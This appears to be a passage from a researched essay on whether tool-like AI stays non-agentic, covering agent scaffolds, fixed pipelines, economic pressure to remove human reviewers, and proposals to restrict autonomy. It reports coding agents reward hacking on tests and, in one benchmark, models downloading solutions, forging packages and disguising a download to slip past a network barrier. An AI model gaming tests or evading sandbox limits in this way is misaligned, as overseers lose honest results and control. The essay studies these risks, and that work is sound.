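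In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents' reward hacking got worse as the programs they had to write got longer. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap due to reward hacking was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it was 100. Farquhar and colleagues feared this, since a longer task offers more places to hide a shortcut. The results fit less well with the claim that more effective systems are more driven, because the more capable models cheated less. Some of the cheating may come from models that can't do the work and only try to pass the tests.

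Reward-seeking grew in OpenAI's o3 even though most of Højmark and colleagues' test tasks were short, which is closer to what Christiano expected. This growth also fits Soares's second claim, that a system may end up with a target its developers didn't choose.

None of these results shows how well a system could do long tasks if training had limited its planning. Lindner told Filan that developers who reward the individual steps of a model's reasoning typically still train on the sum of those rewards, which lets later success reinforce earlier steps. He most wanted to see MONA tested on a realistic agent. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of a coding agent on projects lasting several days, one on the final result and the other on hourly approval, then cancel some of the projects halfway. If the second copy finished nearly as many projects as the first and gave up the cancelled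 ones more readily, the link Soares draws between competence and wanting would look much weaker.

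## Would a non-agentic system stay non-agentic in use?

Even if developers train a model that has no goals of its own and plans only one step ahead, their customers can write a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers. Whether the system stays non-agentic in use depends on how hard that program is to write and how much customers gain from it.

### An agent in sixty lines

Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, show that the program needs only about 60 lines. In outline, it works like this:

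```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = the marked command in reply
    if command is "exit": stop
    result  = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
```

This is the simplest form of scaffold. The history is text that begins with a task, such as fixing an error in a file, and an instruction to mark any command for the computer. If a command fails or takes longer than 30 seconds, the program can add the error message to the history so the next reply can correct the mistake.

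The main part of the published version, *mini-swe-agent*, is about 100 lines of code, and the only tool it gives the model is bash, a standard command line. With a strong model it solves more than 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked for clarity. The maintainers of SWE-bench use this agent to compare language models because it adds so little. In 2024 the same team put a lot of effort into special tools for an earlier agent, but a year later better models no longer needed most of them.

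Developers had also trained these models with reinforcement learning, so the scores don't show how well the loop would work around a pure predictor. The code for a predictor would be slightly different: it could list several possible commands, get the predictor's probability that each would lead to a finished task, and run the command with the highest probability. This is Karnofsky's search program with "execute" in the last line. LawZero's Predictor could supply the probabilities.

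### Fixed pipelines and agents

In 2024, letting a model choose its own steps often made the results worse. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a software repair pipeline that always follows the same steps, so the model never decides what to do next. The model picks out suspicious files, then narrows them down to particular functions and lines. It writes 40 candidate repairs, and the program tests them and submits the most common one among those that do best.

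With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this pipeline solved 96 of 300 problems (32 per cent) at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, which let the same model choose its own commands, solved 55 at $2.53. Some commercial systems solved more than either, up to 43 per cent, but their makers had not released the code. Xia and colleagues thought agents struggled because a run could take 30 or 40 turns and the models were poor at recognising misleading information, so one early mistake could spoil everything after it. OpenAI used the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

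*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists a simplified version of the pipeline at 42.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The minimal agent later scored 74 per cent, but it also used better models, so comparing fixed and flexible designs that use the same model is more informative.

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, wrote a fixed workflow by hand for each of 19 tasks, then gave the same tools to a model that planned as it went. *OOPMAS* (2026) describes a system that writes a new workflow for every question, and compares it with one that finds a single workflow in advance and reuses it. *VulnResolver* (2026) takes a pipeline for repairing security flaws, modelled on Agentless, and adds agents that explore the code.

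| Source | Task and model | Fixed steps | Model chooses some or all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Software problems, GPT-4o | 32% | 18% |
| *VulnResolver* | Security flaws | 49% | 75% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Financial questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 32% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Working out dates, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84% | 93% |
| *OOPMAS* | Mixed questions, GPT-5-nano | 65% | 51% |
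| *OOPMAS* | Mixed questions, GPT-5.2 | about 65% | 92% |

The last two rows suggest why the balance has shifted. The fixed workflow scored about the same with a weak model as with a strong one, while the flexible system scored 41 points higher with the strong model. A fixed sequence of steps limits the damage from a weak model's bad decisions, but it also seems to prevent a strong model from using its better judgment. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports something similar for research tasks. Replacing a weaker model with Claude Opus 4.7 raised the success rate by 11.5 points for the minimal agent but by only 6.1 for Claude Code, a more elaborate scaffold.

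Fixed workflows are still in demand. On the financial questions, the flexible system cost about eight times as much as the fixed one and was less accurate. Kumar and colleagues also note that companies usually run fixed workflows in their products because these are simpler and their costs are easier to predict. A firm that processes the same kind of invoice every day gains little from a model that decides each time how to do it.

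Agents can now solve nearly all the tasks in a programming benchmark meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed the benchmark's faulty tasks and tested agents on the remaining 642. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4 per cent. A minimal agent using Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved 97.5 per cent. The gap was larger on the 51 hardest tasks, where the two solved 98 and 88 per cent respectively.

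Dan and colleagues also ran three open-weight models, each in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. All three scaffolds were agent loops, so the experiment can't show how well a fixed pipeline would have done. But it shows that someone with a capable model needs to add very little to it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that further work on a scaffold mostly improves safety and ease of use, not the share of tasks completed.

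A command line also lets the model do far more than the task requires. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of its 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. With the internet closed, some models forged software packages they could not download. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the only address the researchers had left open, but the barrier blocked it.

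### The price of waiting for a person

Whether people turn a tool into an agent depends on whether they have a reason to, as well as on how easy it is. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern argued that they will have two reasons: agents are worth more because they don't wait for people, and agents also become more intelligent.

The argument about waiting is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes a share *s* of the total time, and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Making the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.8, making it a hundred times as fast does so by 1.98, and no improvement to the software can more than double the overall speed.

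The pressure to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the AI improves. If the delivery firm's planner takes an hour to prepare routes and the dispatcher takes an hour to review them, removing the review makes the process twice as fast. If the planner takes six minutes, removing the review makes it eleven times as fast. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them too.

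The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

But Amdahl's law limits how fast one job can finish, not how many jobs a firm can do at once. Ten dispatchers can review ten sets of routes at the same time, so the firm can often avoid delays by hiring more reviewers. Trading is an extreme case because a price may last only microseconds. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, which lost a fortune in 2012 because of faulty trading software, as an example of how hard it is for people to step in when a system runs too fast for them to follow.

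### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data and computation. Suppose the delivery firm wants to find the heaviest load with which a van can still stop in 20 metres, and knows only that this limit is below 1,000 kilograms. Finding it to within about a kilogram would take on the order of a thousand tests if the loads were chosen at random, but only about ten if a program always tested the middle of the remaining range.

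AlphaGo, a more impressive example, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions missing from the human games. A predictor trained only on records of competent people has similar gaps in its training data, because such people avoid the worst mistakes and leave few examples of how to recover from them.

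Gwern counts many other things as useful actions, including selecting which parts of the input a network weights most heavily and how long it keeps calculating. This makes the word "agent" too broad for the argument to work against tools. Modern language models all weight some parts of their input more heavily than others, even those trained only to predict text. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer. A designer can allow all of this and still leave every action outside the computer to a person.

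Experiments in the world are different because somebody has to carry them out. A tool can recommend the most informative load and let a mechanic test the van, just as LawZero's proposed system would recommend experiments. The firm then needs ten tests whether or not the program drives the van. The tool's remaining disadvantage is the wait for the mechanic, so to that extent the argument about learning is the same as the argument about speed.

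A system gains a further advantage by learning from the results of its own outputs, even if it still produces the same kind of output. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning on the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". Although both systems only displayed a list of videos, YouTube made a large commercial gain by changing what the recommender was disposed to pursue.

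Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, may also have become agentic in use. Gwern suspects that Google constantly tests versions of it to find which get the most use, and calls the result a "secret agent". Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the drivers and the traffic. If Google keeps the versions that do best, it is selecting them for their effects on drivers, regardless of how each version calculates a route.

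### Does an agent include every tool?

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it has every strategy open to a tool, plus others. Its best strategy therefore can't be worse than the tool's, and it is better where actions help.

The mathematics is trivial and correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, while developers get whatever strategy training finds. Gwern states two of the assumptions the argument requires. The agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may need more data.

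The proof leaves out the cost of making the agent safe. Suppose the delivery firm earns £1,000 a day if the planner controls the vans directly and £900, after wages, if a dispatcher approves the routes. Without the dispatcher, an accident costing £200,000 happens one day in 1,000, which averages £200 a day. With the dispatcher, it happens one day in 10,000, which averages £20 a day. After accident costs, the agent is worth £800 a day and the tool £880.

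A perfect agent would avoid the accidents and win the comparison, as the proof requires. The firm doesn't have a perfect agent, and measuring how far its planner falls short also costs money. But if other people pay for the accidents, the firm compares £1,000 with £900 and removes the dispatcher anyway.

### Half a million lines of code and a single number

The argument about waiting now applies very well to programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Genewein and colleagues list this port among the tasks that almost anyone could afford if costs keep falling.

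Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. Reading them at one line per second would take 149 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour workdays. The engineer could supervise the port but could not have read and approved every line in the time it took. A rule requiring such approval would have made reading the slowest part of the project, however fast Claude worked.

The port needed autonomy, but it didn't obviously need many affordances, because an agent can translate a program inside an isolated copy of the code. Opus 5 reached its 99.4 per cent with no internet access except the connection to the model. For work like this, a firm gives up much less by restricting what an agent can reach than by restricting how often it acts without asking.

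Forecasting supports a different conclusion. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

These forecasting bots compete by submitting probabilities, so a bot can match professional forecasters without any power to act on its forecasts. That counts against the idea that restricting outputs must make a system stupid. But the bots typically search for news before they answer, and many call a language model several times and combine the results. They aren't pure predictors, because they choose what to read, as Gwern would expect, though only the forecast's readers can act on it.

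The pressure to add autonomy therefore depends on what the customer is buying. A customer can use a probability as soon as they read it, but half a million lines of recommended code are useful only after someone or something has installed them and got them running. A forecasting system can come under the same pressure if the customer wants to trade on its forecasts within a second.

### Autonomy as a design choice

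If autonomy depended only on ability, more capable systems would always need less supervision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose the two separately. Even a highly capable agent can consult its user before every action. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each defined by the user's role. For the delivery firm, they might look like this:

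| The dispatcher's role | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the routes and asks the planner for help |
| Collaborator | Divides the work with the planner, edits its routes and can take over |
| Consultant | Answers the planner's questions and comments on its routes |
| Approver | Decides only the cases that the planner refers |
| Observer | Watches the planner and can switch it off |

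The same planner could run at any of these levels. The essay gives good reasons to choose a low one, such as keeping somebody accountable in high-stakes work or letting people practise a skill. It also proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would describe a particular agent's behaviour for other developers and agents.

Developers can make this choice, but it doesn't bind their customers. In the 60-line program, human approval would be one extra line before the command runs, and anyone with the code can delete it. Users of commercial products often don't need to edit code, because they can switch off permission requests, as many users of Anthropic's coding agent do. A buyer could learn from a certificate how an agent behaved when the outside body examined it, but the certificate would have to lapse when someone changed the scaffold. People who write their own loop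 around a downloaded model wouldn't apply for one.

### Barring a combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, at least until people know how to control them. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which might be extremely intelligent but narrow, or general but under constant supervision.

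Under his plan, companies would report how much computing power they use to train and run AI. Governments would set hard caps on both uses, which they could enforce through the few companies that make specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. Regulators would require stronger safety guarantees for riskier systems.

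Strict liability addresses the gap in the delivery example. If the firm has to pay for every accident, it compares £800 a day with £880 and keeps the dispatcher. This works only for harms the firm can afford to pay for. If an accident costs £200 million and the firm has assets of £200,000, it can lose no more than those assets. Liability therefore does least to discourage the disasters that worry Aguirre most, and preventing them would depend more on the caps.

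The caps would become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls roughly threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a system under an unchanged cap could do what once took 81 times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, against the wishes of everyone whose existing systems were close to the limit.

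Autonomy is also much easier to add than generality or intelligence. A company could release a general and highly intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could make it autonomous the same day by running it in a loop. To prevent this, regulators would have to treat every such model as potentially autonomous or control what customers run. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run AI would restrict the largest and fastest systems, but a small firm running a model in a loop might stay under it.

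Aguirre acknowledges the opposition from companies competing for a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, and from governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. He writes that what is missing is the political and social will to take control of AI development. Stronger evidence of danger might create that will, but it might also persuade each government that coming second would be too dangerous.

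### Only pixels on a screen

Byrnes once thought that restricting AI to oracles would make international agreement easier. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, which he has since disowned, assumes that researchers have already learned to build honest oracles and discusses whether people would stick to them. Byrnes expected that a more powerful and less safe design would always be available, so people would have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles seemed a good place to stop because they could already help with science and difficult decisions.

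He also thought the agreement would be easier to enforce. If companies ran agents with built-in limits, a rogue employee could remove the limits and have an unrestricted agent. Turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more work, though he admitted the barrier was probably not very high. Inspectors could also check compliance with a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." It would be much harder to agree on how small an agent's impact must be to count as safe.

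One commenter replied that keeping people technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that fast-moving businesses have strong reasons to remove them. The same commenter saw no clear line between AGI and the narrower AI that Byrnes would have left alone, and thought a government or company that had profited from each upgrade would insist that the next one was still narrow, especially if a competitor might make it first. Another participant suggested restricting access to computer chips instead, but warned that this could leave a large stock of hardware ready for a sudden advance.

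The minimal agent is an even more direct problem for Byrnes's rule. Its model produces only text, which it could just as well display on a screen. A separate program runs the commands in that text, and software can also read text from a screen. Inspectors who checked only the model would find that it complied, so to enforce the rule they would also have to find out what was reading the screen.
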